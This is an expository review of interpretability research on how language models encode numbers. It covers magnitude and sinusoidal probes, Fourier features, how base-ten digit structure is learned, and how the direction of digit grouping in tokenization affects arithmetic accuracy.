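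In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained such probes on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which all use single-digit tokens. They used 9,000 addition questions, 1,000 for each number length from two to ten digits. The predicted and true logarithms correlated very highly at every layer, including the first. But at every layer, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number.

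The high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. With equally many numbers of each length, length alone explains about 99% of the variance in the logarithm, so a probe that detected only the number of digits would score almost perfectly. At the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions for numbers of the same length did bunch together. By layer 10, the predictions were much closer to the true values.

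As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained probes to predict a random number of the same length that was not in the question. These probes did consistently worse, so the hidden states contain information about a number beyond its length. Non-linear probes did not clearly outperform linear ones.

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) used the same kind of probe on seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their questions mixed ordinary numerals with scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10². At the best layer of Mistral 7B, the median error was about 2.3%. For numbers in real scientific papers, it was about 19%.

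They attribute the lower figure to probes that had adapted to one narrow type of prompt. A probe trained on both notations could handle both, but one trained only on ordinary numerals did much worse on scientific notation (R² = 0.56), and one trained only on scientific notation did even worse on ordinary numerals (R² = 0.34). The models may therefore represent magnitude somewhat differently in each notation.

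### What a 2% error leaves open

The table shows what an estimate of 578 can determine at different levels of error.

| Error | Possible numbers | Digits it determines |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | About 486 to 688 | None |
| 2.3% | About 565 to 591 | The hundreds digit; the tens digit could be 6, 7, 8 or 9 |
| 1% | 573 to 583 | The hundreds digit; the tens digit could be 7 or 8 |
| 0.08% | 578 | All three |

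The median error is 2.3%, so half of the estimates are further off than that. For a number close to a multiple of 100, such as 503, an error of 2.3% can make even the hundreds digit wrong.

A probe could also reach this accuracy without any separate representation of size. Suppose a hidden state contains only the number's length and its individual digits, in a form that lets the probe give every digit its own weight. The probe can then estimate the number's logarithm by adding one amount for the length and one for each digit. The sum is only approximate because the same digit affects the logarithm more in some numbers than in others. Changing the tens digit from 0 to 7 makes 108 about 65% larger but 908 only about 8% larger, and the probe has to add the same amount to both logarithms. For evenly spread numbers, the best probe of this kind has a median error of a little over 2%, about the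 same as the best result from Yuchi and colleagues.

A linear probe for a number's magnitude would do worse if the model represented each digit only as a point on a circle. On a circle, 9 is next to 0, and a weighted sum of a point's two coordinates can capture only about 63% of the variation in a digit. An accurate probe therefore suggests that the model holds something besides a single perfect circle for each digit, but this could be another representation of the digits rather than the value of the whole number.

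### Does the model use the size?

Zhu and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B with sums of four-digit numbers. They shifted the hidden state at six consecutive layers along the direction their probe had learned for the answer. This worked best at layers 14 to 19, where the model gave a larger answer in 73% of cases. Scaling up the whole hidden state had a much weaker effect.

But they counted any larger answer as a success. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 changed from 6455 to 12515. When they instead calculated the push that should produce a particular new value, the model kept giving its original answer. The direction affects the size of the answer, but they could not use it to set the answer precisely.

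Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that models add numbers digit by digit. Mistral reads 5678 as four tokens, and at each token a probe can estimate the number so far, such as 567 at the 7. For the sum 5678 + 1234 = 6912, they replaced the hidden state at the 7 with the one from the third 9 in 9999. That hidden state contains an estimate of 999, but the model answered 6932, as if only the 7 had become a 9. Replacing the hidden state at any of the other three digits also changed only that digit's contribution. In this example, the model added the digits and did not use the running estimates.

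### Comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580

Comparing two numbers is a more natural use for magnitude than adding them. Yuchi and colleagues gave models one worked example, then asked questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The seven open models got between 50% and 70% right, where chance is 50%. GPT-4.1, a larger closed model, got 94%. The open models did not have this difficulty when both numbers were in the same notation.

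The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the end of the question to predict which number was larger. The classifier was right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, depending on the model. They conclude that the models contain information about numbers that their answers don't reflect.

This information did not come from the magnitude probe. When two numbers were less than about 15% apart, comparing the probe's estimates of them was no more accurate than chance, and 570 and 580 are less than 2% apart. The classifier also did worse on close pairs, but in four of the seven models it was much more accurate than the magnitude estimates. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that these models carry out the comparison internally.

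The gap between the classifier and the models' answers exists partly because the classifier had 8,000 labelled examples and the models had one. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always chose the second number, and the right answer was also second in an example the researchers used. When the researchers reversed that example, Llama 2 switched to the first number. All the models improved with more examples.

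After fine-tuning on the same 8,000 questions, the open models' average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%, compared with 96% for the classifier. Training the models to improve the classifier's accuracy as well raised their own average to 95%. Doing the same for the magnitude probe did not help. These results connect the models' answers to the internal comparison, but not to the magnitude estimate.

### Reading the exact value from waves

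In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) argue that magnitude probes are inaccurate because they fit the wrong pattern. When researchers plot the main directions of variation in number embeddings against the numbers, they usually see waves. Kadlčík and colleagues therefore built a sinusoidal probe, which fits a combination of waves instead of a straight line.

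The probe's inputs were the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in Llama 3, Phi-4 and OLMo 2, where each of these numbers is one token. Each number has only one embedding per model, so the probe has to identify test numbers from a pattern it learned from other numbers.

The probe uses a learned matrix to reduce the embedding to 100 values. For each candidate number from 0 to 999, it evaluates a fixed set of sine and cosine waves at that number and uses a second learned matrix to turn the results into another 100 values. The candidate's score is the dot product of the two lists, and the probe predicts the candidate with the highest score.

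In a simplified case, the embedding of n contains the number's position in several cycles with periods T. The score for candidate k is then

s(k) = Σ_T a_T cos(2π(n − k)/T),

where a_T is the weight of each cycle. Every term is at its maximum when k = n. Other candidates may match n in some of the cycles, but if one of the periods is 1,000, no other number from 0 to 999 matches it in all of them.

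This probe was almost perfectly accurate on most of the models and consistently better than linear and logarithmic probes. In Llama 3 1B, it decoded only 0, 4, 977 and 999 incorrectly. When Kadlčík and colleagues gave it random vectors or shuffled the embeddings, its accuracy fell to zero.

OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern and the probe did poorly, but the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A model can evidently do accurate arithmetic without regular waves in its embeddings.

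*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, by some of the same researchers, extended sinusoidal probes from embeddings to hidden states in six models from the same three families. The numbers appeared in ordinary text, including recipes, medical codes and legal documents. The team's new version of the probe also learns the period, height and starting point of each wave.

Sinusoidal probes were more than 90% accurate in most cases on numbers they had not been trained on. Nearly all the results below 80% came from the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one middle layer also worked well on the other middle layers. The training text mattered more than the layer. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did not work well on ordinary text.

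The team also tested whether the waves affect a model's answers. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, they shifted its hidden state towards the wave pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division. These are best-case figures, because the team chose the most effective strength of shift for each layer.

These results strongly suggest that models hold the values of numbers as well as their digits. Levy and Geva's probe could not recover a number below 2,000 from a single angle, but several waves together can identify any number below 1,000. The slow waves show roughly where the number lies, and the fast ones add precision. The evidence is less direct for longer numbers, because the team recovered each three-digit chunk separately, not the value of the whole number.

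### Are waves different from digits?

The exact value of a number below 1,000 and its three digits are the same information, so high probing accuracy alone cannot show which of them a model stores. The two kinds of representation differ in how the hidden state changes from one number to the next.

Three waves with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000 are like the hands of a clock. The hour hand moves gradually from 5 to 6, while the hour on a digital clock changes all at once. The table gives the angles for 579 and 580 under the two systems.

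| | Units digit or period 10 | Tens digit or period 100 | Hundreds digit or period 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate digits, 579 | 324° | 252° | 180° |
| Separate digits, 580 | 0° | 288° | 180° |
| Waves, 579 | 324° | 284.4° | 208.44° |
| Waves, 580 | 0° | 288° | 208.8° |

The units angle is the same in both systems, but the tens angle jumps only in the digit system. From 499 to 500, all three digit angles jump by 36°, while the angles of the two slower waves hardly change. The wave system therefore keeps numbers of similar size close together even when several digits change. The slowest wave's angle tracks the number's size, except that it puts 999 next to 0.

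A sinusoidal probe could succeed even if the model represents each digit separately, because it can reproduce the jumps in the digits by adding faster waves. Similarly, a circular probe for the tens digit could succeed even if the model represents the number on a cycle of 100. A better test would be to remove the effect of the units digit and check whether the hidden state changes more between 579 and 580, where the tens digit changes, than between 578 and 579.

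Real embeddings also contain many more than three waves. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* found that the models it compared shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. A strong wave does not guarantee that a probe can sort numbers by their position in that wave's cycle, and Fu and colleagues test this separately.

### Similar digits or similar size

Models' judgements of similarity also point to a mixture of digits and magnitude. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. The other measure depends on relative size and is, in effect,

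d = 1 − (smaller number / larger number).

The number 785 is closer to 685 than to 791 by edit distance (one change versus two), but much closer to 791 by relative size (a distance of 0.008, versus 0.127 for 685).

Averaged across the models, the two measures together explained 73% of the variation in the ratings. Relative size alone explained 61% and edit distance alone 21%. Writing the numbers in the form int(785), which in programming marks a whole number, reduced the share explained by edit distance to 16%. Writing them as str(785), which marks a string of characters, raised it to 31%. Both measures still influenced the ratings in both contexts.

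For numbers of equal length, edit distance mostly counts the digits that differ. In Llama 3.1, 785 and 685 are single tokens, so the model must have learned that they share an 8 and a 5. Marjieh and colleagues chose numbers below 1,000 because they assumed each was a single token in all six models. This is probably wrong for Mixtral, because its developer, Mistral, uses tokenizers that split numbers into single digits.

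The question "How similar are the two numbers?" could reasonably refer to either kind of similarity, so the researchers also asked a question with only one right answer. A user needs a compound at 785 parts per million and has to choose between test tubes with 685 and 791. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of such questions, Llama 3.1 70B in 11% and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the error rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%. Shared digits can thus distort a model's judgement of size, although GPT-4o almost always avoided the mistake.

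### Where numbers gain a digit

If models held only a smooth scale of magnitude, there should be no extra gap between their hidden states for 9 and 10 or for 99 and 100. Cacioli measured the distances between hidden states for the numbers 4 to 20 in six models, averaged over several sentences. He compared these distances with two predictions. One was the difference between the numbers' logarithms, and the other added a fixed amount when only one of the numbers was below 10.

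The second prediction fitted better at every main layer he analysed, in all six models. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as the average step between other neighbouring numbers. He found no such effect at 15, which he used as a control.

The jump appears even in the two versions of Llama 3 8B, where 9 and 10 are one token each, so these models must have learned from text to treat one-digit and two-digit numbers differently. The other four models use one more token for 10 than for 9, which could explain the jump in them. The effect was smallest in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, and Cacioli concludes that a change in the number of tokens strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it.

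The results at 100 do not agree well with this conclusion. Llama 3's token count does not change there either, but adding the boundary improved the fit more in Llama 3 than in Mistral, Gemma 2 or Qwen 2.5, which need an extra token at 100. Only Phi-3.5 showed a larger improvement.

Cacioli pushed hidden states in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 along his probe's direction for numbers below ten. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence in its comparisons by 0.62, about 70 times as much as a random push did. At layer 16, where the boundary was clearer in the hidden states, the change was only 0.02. His earlier work on magnitude found the same mismatch.

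A digit code could also explain the jumps. The number gains a tens digit from 9 to 10 and a hundreds digit from 99 to 100. In the control at 15, only the units digit changes from 14. The control at 150 also changes the tens digit, but so do several other steps in the range around it. Measuring the steps from 19 to 20 and from 199 to 200, where the first digit changes but the length does not, would show whether the models respond to a number's length or just to its digits.

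## Why is the pattern in base ten?

Llama 3 represents 578 as a single token, so nothing in its input shows that the number ends in 8. Yet a linear probe on the trained model's embeddings can recover the last digit of almost every number from 0 to 999. Experiments on small models have found that training on either ordinary text or addition with multi-token numbers produces this structure.

### Waves in the embeddings

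Research on this question relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence of values as a sum of regular waves. Researchers put the embeddings in numerical order, from e(0) to e(N − 1), so that each entry of the vectors forms a sequence of N values. For a wave with frequency ν, and therefore period 1/ν, the transform gives

F_ν = (1/√N) Σ_n e(n) exp(−2πiνn).

The squared length ‖F_ν‖² is the wave's power, added up over all entries of the embedding.

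Any property that depends only on the last digit repeats every ten numbers. The only waves that fit this pattern complete a whole number of cycles in ten steps, so their periods are 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. The wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. Peaks at these periods are a sign of the last digit but not of the tens digit, which repeats every 100 numbers.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and similar peaks in other models. They then trained GPT-2 XL further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. Removing the slow waves from the outputs of its layers cut its accuracy to 6%, and removing the fast ones cut it to 27%. Removing slow waves from the MLPs led to errors of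 10, 50 or 100, while removing fast waves from attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from other tokens, led to errors smaller than 6. The slow waves thus supplied the approximate size of the answer and the fast ones its last digit.

The same network developed no peaks when trained on addition alone from random weights. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version of GPT-2 got only 54% right when trained this way, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it the text-trained model's embeddings and kept them fixed. They concluded that models learn the waves from text. However, they transferred the entire embeddings, so other information in them may have contributed to the improvement.

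### Why a peak is not enough

In 2026 the same four researchers and a fifth, Mikhail Belkin, showed that the peaks are weaker evidence than they had seemed. Fu and colleagues found them in every text-trained system they examined, including word embeddings that predate modern language models, and in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. The count probably has these peaks because people write round numbers more often, which makes it jump at every multiple of ten and, to a lesser extent, of five. But the count cannot distinguish 21 from 27 if both are equally common, and a probe trained on it could not identify last digits.

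The Fourier peaks can be misleading because the transform combines many numbers. Between 0 and 999, 100 numbers end in 8. If their embeddings differ slightly on average from those of the other numbers, the difference adds up to a peak. A probe has to classify each number on its own, so a small average difference helps little if the embeddings of numbers ending in 8 also vary widely.

Fu and colleagues prove a theorem about this. They sort the numbers by n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, which for T = 10 is the last digit. Adding up the power of all waves that repeat every T numbers gives a total, Φ_T, which is proportional to the spread of the group averages. The theorem has two parts:

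- If Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can find the remainder more often than by chance.
- Φ_T can be as large as one likes while the best linear probe remains arbitrarily close to chance.

The first part holds for logistic regression, the kind of probe they train, but not for every linear classifier. Suppose the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are −1, 0, 1 and 0. The even and odd numbers' embeddings both average 0, so there is no power at period 2. But classifying a number as even if its embedding is above 0.5, and as odd otherwise, gets three of the four right.

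To prove the second part, they construct embeddings that consist of a single value:

e(n) = A × (n mod T) + B × ⌊n/T⌋,

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n divided by T, rounded down. For T = 10 and n = 578, this is 8A + 57B. The constant A separates the last digits, while B spreads out numbers that have the same last digit. Φ_T depends only on A.

In their illustration, A is 5. If B is 0.03, all numbers ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, and those ending in 9 start at 45, so a probe can read the last digit of every number. If B is 31, the number 578 lies at 1807, between 581 at 1803 and 582 at 1808, and all ten last digits are mixed together along the line. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten stretches, one for each digit, and gets only about 11% of the numbers right. The wave with period 10 has exactly the same power as before. That is about 2.6 times the power of waves with neighbouring periods,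 so the peak remains visible.

The proof requires B to be above 45, where that ratio is 1.2 or less, so it applies better to large power than to a prominent peak. Trained networks provide stronger evidence that peaks can be misleading.

### What a model learns from text

Fu and colleagues trained several networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, using Llama 3's tokenizer. The networks included a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory.

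The LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's, but a linear probe for the last digit reached a Cohen's κ of only 0.02 on them, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.85 on the transformer's. In the LSTM, the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that they obscured the differences between digits. The researchers suggest that the LSTM's embeddings contain little beyond how common each number is. Adding residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, raised the LSTM's κ to 0.39. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two newer designs that also carry a running memory, reached 0.78 and 0.77 with the same training algorithm as the transformer.

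To find out what in the text teaches a transformer the last digit, they changed the training data or limited which tokens could interact. The table gives κ for the last digit and for telling odd from even.

| Training condition | Last digit | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| At most 8 number tokens can interact | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| At most 2 number tokens can interact | 0.53 | 0.90 |
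| No number tokens can interact | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw | 0.01 | −0.06 |

The Fourier peaks were nearly identical in all these conditions. Even the random draws preserved the peaks, because they kept each number's overall frequency.

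In the swap condition, each text received a run of numbers from other documents, in their original order. This preserved the patterns between successive numbers but broke the link between numbers and the surrounding words. The drop from 0.85 to 0.29 shows that this link matters a great deal. When number tokens could not interact with one another, the words alone still gave a κ of 0.45, or about half of all last digits correct. Fu and colleagues do not identify which words are responsible. Ordinal endings are one plausible clue, since 21st, 31st and 571st share "st", but 22nd does not.

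Neighbouring numbers provide further clues. Allowing up to eight number tokens to interact recovered most of the remaining difference. This may help because lists, tables and ranges often contain numbers in regular steps, but the experiment does not separate these cases.

The last digit also determines the remainder after division by 5, but the probe for that remainder reached a κ of only 0.64 on the original transformer. A linear probe for this remainder has to group 3 with 8, 4 with 9 and so on, which requires clear waves with periods of 5 or 2.5. These waves were evidently weaker or noisier in this model than the waves with periods 2 and 10. The κ of 0.35 for remainders after division by 4 is about what a probe would get if it could only distinguish odd from even and had to guess beyond that. The small model had learned the last digit fairly well, but the probes give little sign that it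 had learned more.

The embeddings of larger models contain regular patterns that do not follow the decimal system, consistent with the many frequencies that sinusoidal probes found. In Llama 3 8B, κ was at least 0.99 for both the last digit and the remainder after division by 3, which depends on all the digits. In DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, κ was 0.84 for division by 7 and 0.92 for division by 9. The experiments on small models do not explain where these patterns come from.

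Structure learned from text also seemed to help with arithmetic. When the researchers further trained two of the small transformers on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the one first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one first trained on random numbers. The second model had also missed everything else a model can learn about numbers from text, so its slower progress cannot be attributed to last digits alone.

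### Learning digits from addition

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, starting from random values. In one setting, each number had one to nine digits and took up to three tokens. In the other, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token. They used two training algorithms, Muon and AdamW, with two random starts for each.

With longer numbers, κ for the last digit was 1.00 under both algorithms. With single-token numbers, it stayed between −0.05 and 0.00 in all four runs. The single-token setting had only about 500,000 different sums, and each model trained on them about 1,000 times, so it could memorise them. But one of the AdamW runs learned to solve sums outside its training data, and the last digit still could not be read from its embeddings. A transformer can apparently learn to add three-digit numbers without arranging their tokens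 by last digit.

The two settings differ in the length of the numbers as well as in the number of tokens. A further experiment kept the length fixed at six digits and changed the tokenizer. One version split numbers into three-digit tokens, and the other gave most numbers a single token. Only the three-digit version developed the peaks and a readable last digit. The single-token version may have failed because six-digit numbers need a vocabulary of up to a million tokens, so each appears rarely. But rarity cannot explain the earlier failure with numbers below 1,000, where every token was common.

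Decimal waves can help with addition even when each number is a single token. In *FoNE*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026) represent each number as one token and calculate its embedding directly from waves instead of letting the model learn it. On six-digit addition, this method needed 64 times less data than ordinary embeddings to reach 99% accuracy. However, training on such sums does not reliably produce the waves.

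### Why chunks lead to sums modulo 1,000

The explanation that Fu and colleagues offer starts from written addition in chunks of three digits:

| | Millions | Thousands | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 8 | 302 | 080 |
| Second number | 1 | 745 | 953 |
| Sum | 10 | 048 | 033 |

The last chunks add up to 1,033. The model has to write 033 and carry 1. The middle chunks, with the carry, add up to 1,048, so it writes 048 and carries 1 again. If a_i and b_i are the chunks in the same column and γ_i is the carry into it, either 0 or 1, the chunk of the answer is

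c_i = (a_i + b_i + γ_i) mod 1000.

The model must therefore give the same output for a total of 33 as for 1,033. Totals run in a cycle of 1,000, as hours do on a clock. If every sum in the examples is below 1,000, none wraps around. Those examples would also be correct on a cycle of 1,111, so they do not favour any particular cycle.

In these networks, the vectors that represent input tokens also determine the scores for output tokens, so training the model to output the correct chunk directly shapes the embeddings. Waves that fit evenly into the cycle have periods such as 1,000, 100, 10, 5 and 2, and those with short periods divide the problem into smaller parts. For example, to find the last digit of the total, a model needs only the last digits of the two chunks and the carry.

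This argument explains why cycles are useful, but not why the period of 10 stands out. A model could in principle separate all the chunks with slow waves alone. A period of 8 also fits evenly into a cycle of 1,000, yet κ for the remainder after division by 8 was below 0.1 in the models trained on nine-digit addition.

The derivation also assumes that chunks in the same position have the same place value, which right-to-left grouping guarantees. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* notes that this grouping also keeps the boundaries in place when a carry makes a number longer. But Fu and colleagues used Llama 3's tokenizer, which groups from the left, and they do not mention changing the grouping for their addition experiments.

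Grouped from the left, the sum in the table becomes 830|208|0 + 174|595|3 = 100|480|33. The last chunks add up to 3, but the model has to write 33. Grouping from the left and from the right gives different chunks for numbers with four, five, seven or eight digits. If the experiment drew the two numbers' lengths evenly and independently from one to nine digits, at least one number had one of these lengths in about 69% of the sums. The equation for c_i does not describe most of these sums as written, because their last chunks have fewer than three digits or their chunks do not line up.

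Left-to-right grouping may still be a more direct reason why the model learns digits. For example, 8302080 + 745953 = 9048033 becomes 830|208|0 + 745|953 = 904|803|3. The middle chunk of the answer is 208 + 595, and the model has to assemble 595 from the last digit of 745 and the first two digits of 953, which requires some way of splitting three-digit tokens. So the result of the nine-digit experiment could be sound even if the published derivation does not fit the tokenizer. Repeating the experiment with both groupings would show which explanation is right.

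### What happens in other bases

If the pattern comes from the decimal system, addition in another base should produce different periods. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. Probes could perfectly read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance.

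The researchers attribute this to the Chinese remainder theorem. When a base is the product of two numbers with no common factor, the remainders after dividing a digit by those two numbers identify the digit. In base 10 the two numbers are 2 and 5. To add 7 and 6, for example, a model can use the fact that 7 is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, while 6 is even and leaves 1. The sum is therefore odd and leaves a remainder of 3, so its last digit must be 3, the only odd digit with that remainder. The model can thus solve two small problems instead of one larger one. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 and has no such split.

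This would explain why 10 stands out among the periods that fit a cycle of 1,000. It also means that writing numbers in a base, and having to carry, is not enough to make a model arrange its embeddings by the digits of that base. But the explanation has had little testing, because only one of the bases studied cannot be split. Base 9 would be a useful addition because it is smaller than 10 and also cannot be split.

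Levy and Geva suggested two reasons why models represent numbers as decimal digits: training text favours base ten, and separate digits tolerate small errors. The experiments with altered text support the first reason and show that much of the effect comes from the words around a number. They offer less support for the second. Tolerating errors should be as useful in base 16 as in base 10, and as useful for single-token sums as for longer ones, yet neither base 16 nor single-token sums led to readable digits.

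That does not rule out the second reason, because the two groups examined different parts of a model. Levy and Geva read digits from hidden states, mostly after several layers, whereas the training experiments covered only embeddings. A network could form digits in later layers without having them in its embeddings. The training experiments also focus on the last digit. Fu and colleagues read the last two and three digits of longer numbers from the hidden states of already trained models, but they did not vary the training, so the origin of the tens and hundreds digits is less certain.

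## How much does the way a number is split change accuracy in arithmetic?

Left-to-right grouping can make addition harder, because the chunks of the answer may not line up with the chunks of the numbers being added. Singh and Strouse measured this effect in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Since then, other researchers have regrouped the digits in open models and trained models from scratch with different chunk sizes. Most found that the split affects accuracy, but how much depends heavily on the model and the length of the numbers.

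### Regrouping digits with commas

OpenAI's interface accepts text rather than tokens, so Singh and Strouse added commas to get right-to-left groups. Their test had 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, ten for each combination of lengths. Either grouping splits numbers of these lengths into three chunks. Each prompt included up to eight solved examples in the same format before the problem. The table shows the results with eight examples.

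| Model | Left-to-right (no commas) | Right-to-left (commas) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% (68 of 90) | 97.8% (88 of 90) |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% (76 of 90) | 98.9% (89 of 90) |

With only one example, GPT-3.5 scored 68.5% without commas (left-to-right grouping) and 95.6% with them. More examples raised the left-to-right score a little, but most of the gap remained.

GPT-3.5's accuracy changed little when Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs, as in 8#302#080. Numbers in some of these formats must be rare in its training text, which suggests that the familiarity of commas in large numbers doesn't fully explain why they helped.

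Commas also add tokens, and a model does some computation at every token, so Singh and Strouse tested whether the extra tokens explained the higher accuracy. In one test, they put commas at the left-to-right boundaries, as in 830,208,0, which made the prompt exactly as long as with ordinary commas. In the other, they left the numbers unchanged and added one or two spaces on each side of the plus and equals signs, which lengthened the prompt from 195 tokens to 213 or 240, compared with 247 for ordinary commas. Neither change brought accuracy close to the right-to-left result. The misplaced commas often lowered accuracy, and in some cases the model "corrected" a number by adding zeros to the end.

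### Errors in the fourth digit

Most of GPT-3.5's errors occurred when a carry made the answer longer than both addends (the numbers being added). Singh and Strouse confirmed this with 1,300 new problems that controlled the lengths of both the addends and the answer. With left-to-right grouping, GPT-3.5 got 94% right when the answer was as long as the longer addend, but only 8.25% when it was longer than both. With right-to-left grouping, it got 25 of the 1,300 wrong.

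The 8.25% is 33 problems solved out of 400. In two others, the model gave no valid answer or one of the wrong length. In the remaining 365, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, sometimes with errors in later digits too.

The fourth digit's position within its token helps to explain this. With left-to-right grouping, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 becomes

830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36.

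The table shows which chunks of the addends supply each digit of the answer.

| Token of the answer | Digits | Calculation | Chunks of the addends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 11 | 8 + 3 = 11 | First (830 and 352) |
| 118 | 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 | First |
| 315 | 3 | 0 + 2 + carried 1 = 3 | First |
| 315 | 1 | 2 + 9 = 11, so write 1 and carry 1 | Second (208 and 945) |
| 315 | 5 | 0 + 4 + carried 1 = 5 | Second |
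| 36 | 3 | 8 + 5 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1 | Second |
| 36 | 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 | Third (0 and 6) |

The fourth digit of the answer, the 3 in 315, depends on the last digits of 830 and 352, while the 1 and the 5 come from 208 and 945. To write the token 315, the model has to combine one column from the first pair of chunks with two columns from the second pair.

There is no such problem if the first addend is 2302080. The answer is then 5831536, which has seven digits like the addends:

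230|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 583|153|6.

With right-to-left grouping, each chunk of the answer is always the sum of the two chunks in the same position, apart from carries. The original problem becomes 8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536, where 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11.

GPT-3.5 could still add accurately when only one addend's chunks lined up with the answer's. This was the case in 600 of the 900 problems where the answer did not gain a digit, because one addend was shorter than the other. The model made only 56 errors in all 900 problems, so it must have solved at least 90% of those 600. It failed when the answer's chunks lined up with neither addend's.

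However, misalignment does not fully explain the errors. The two digits of the token 36 also come from different chunks, yet only the fourth digit was wrong in every wrong answer. At the second token of the answer, the model's probabilities were spread almost as widely as if it were choosing evenly among ten options, even when it chose correctly. Singh and Strouse suggest that the model worked out the last two digits of the token and guessed the first. A random guess would be right 10% of the time, close to the measured accuracy of 8.25%.

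The number of carries in a problem made no clear difference to accuracy. But with both groupings, nearly all the errors outside this group were off by one in the last digit of a token, which is where a carry from the next token would be added. Singh and Strouse therefore suggest that larger chunks might work better in long sums, because carries cross fewer token boundaries.

The failure on longer answers is enough to explain GPT-3.5's 75.6% in the original test. If the numbers are random, about 23% of sums with these lengths have an answer longer than both addends. Accuracy of 8.25% on these sums and 94% on the rest would give about 74% overall. The size of the gap therefore depends on how many such sums the test includes. If all the numbers had seven digits, about 60% of the answers would gain a digit, and overall accuracy would fall to 42% by the same calculation.

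### Restating the problem

GPT-3.5 could largely overcome the problem by rewriting the numbers. When Singh and Strouse gave it examples in which the assistant repeated the sum with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question itself contained commas. Accuracy improved less when the examples used commas only in the answer. The model could evidently convert one grouping into the other, but only did so when it wrote the numbers out.

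Rewriting the numbers takes more tokens. The answer 11831536 has three tokens, but "8,302,080+3,529,456=11,831,536" has 17, if each sign and comma is one token. The extra tokens hardly matter for a single sum, but every number in a long calculation adds more.

The gap between the two groupings was as large in the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 as in the March version. It was smaller in GPT-4, especially in the June version, but widened again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse think larger models are better at overcoming an awkward split, and they presume Turbo is smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models or explained what changed between versions, so their explanation is only a plausible guess.

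### Changing the tokens directly

With an open model, researchers can choose the tokens directly instead of inserting commas. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, such as 8492079913 + 4877278482. The model's own tokenizer splits the first number into 849|207|991|3. Grouping the digits from the right instead, as 8|492|079|913, raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%.

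This test isolates the effect of grouping better than the one with commas, because the text and the number of tokens stay the same. The result is also notable because Llama 3.1's tokenizer never split an unbroken ten-digit number this way during training.

Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* reports a similar test on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, in which right-to-left grouping raised average addition accuracy across numbers of many lengths from 69.9% to 79.1%. The effect depended on the numbers' length, in a pattern that repeated every three digits. When the length was a multiple of three, left-to-right grouping did slightly better in sums with a carry. Right-to-left grouping did better when the numbers were one digit longer, and its lead grew when they were two digits longer. Zheng and colleagues' ten-digit numbers are one digit longer than a multiple of three, a length at which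 right-to-left grouping does better.

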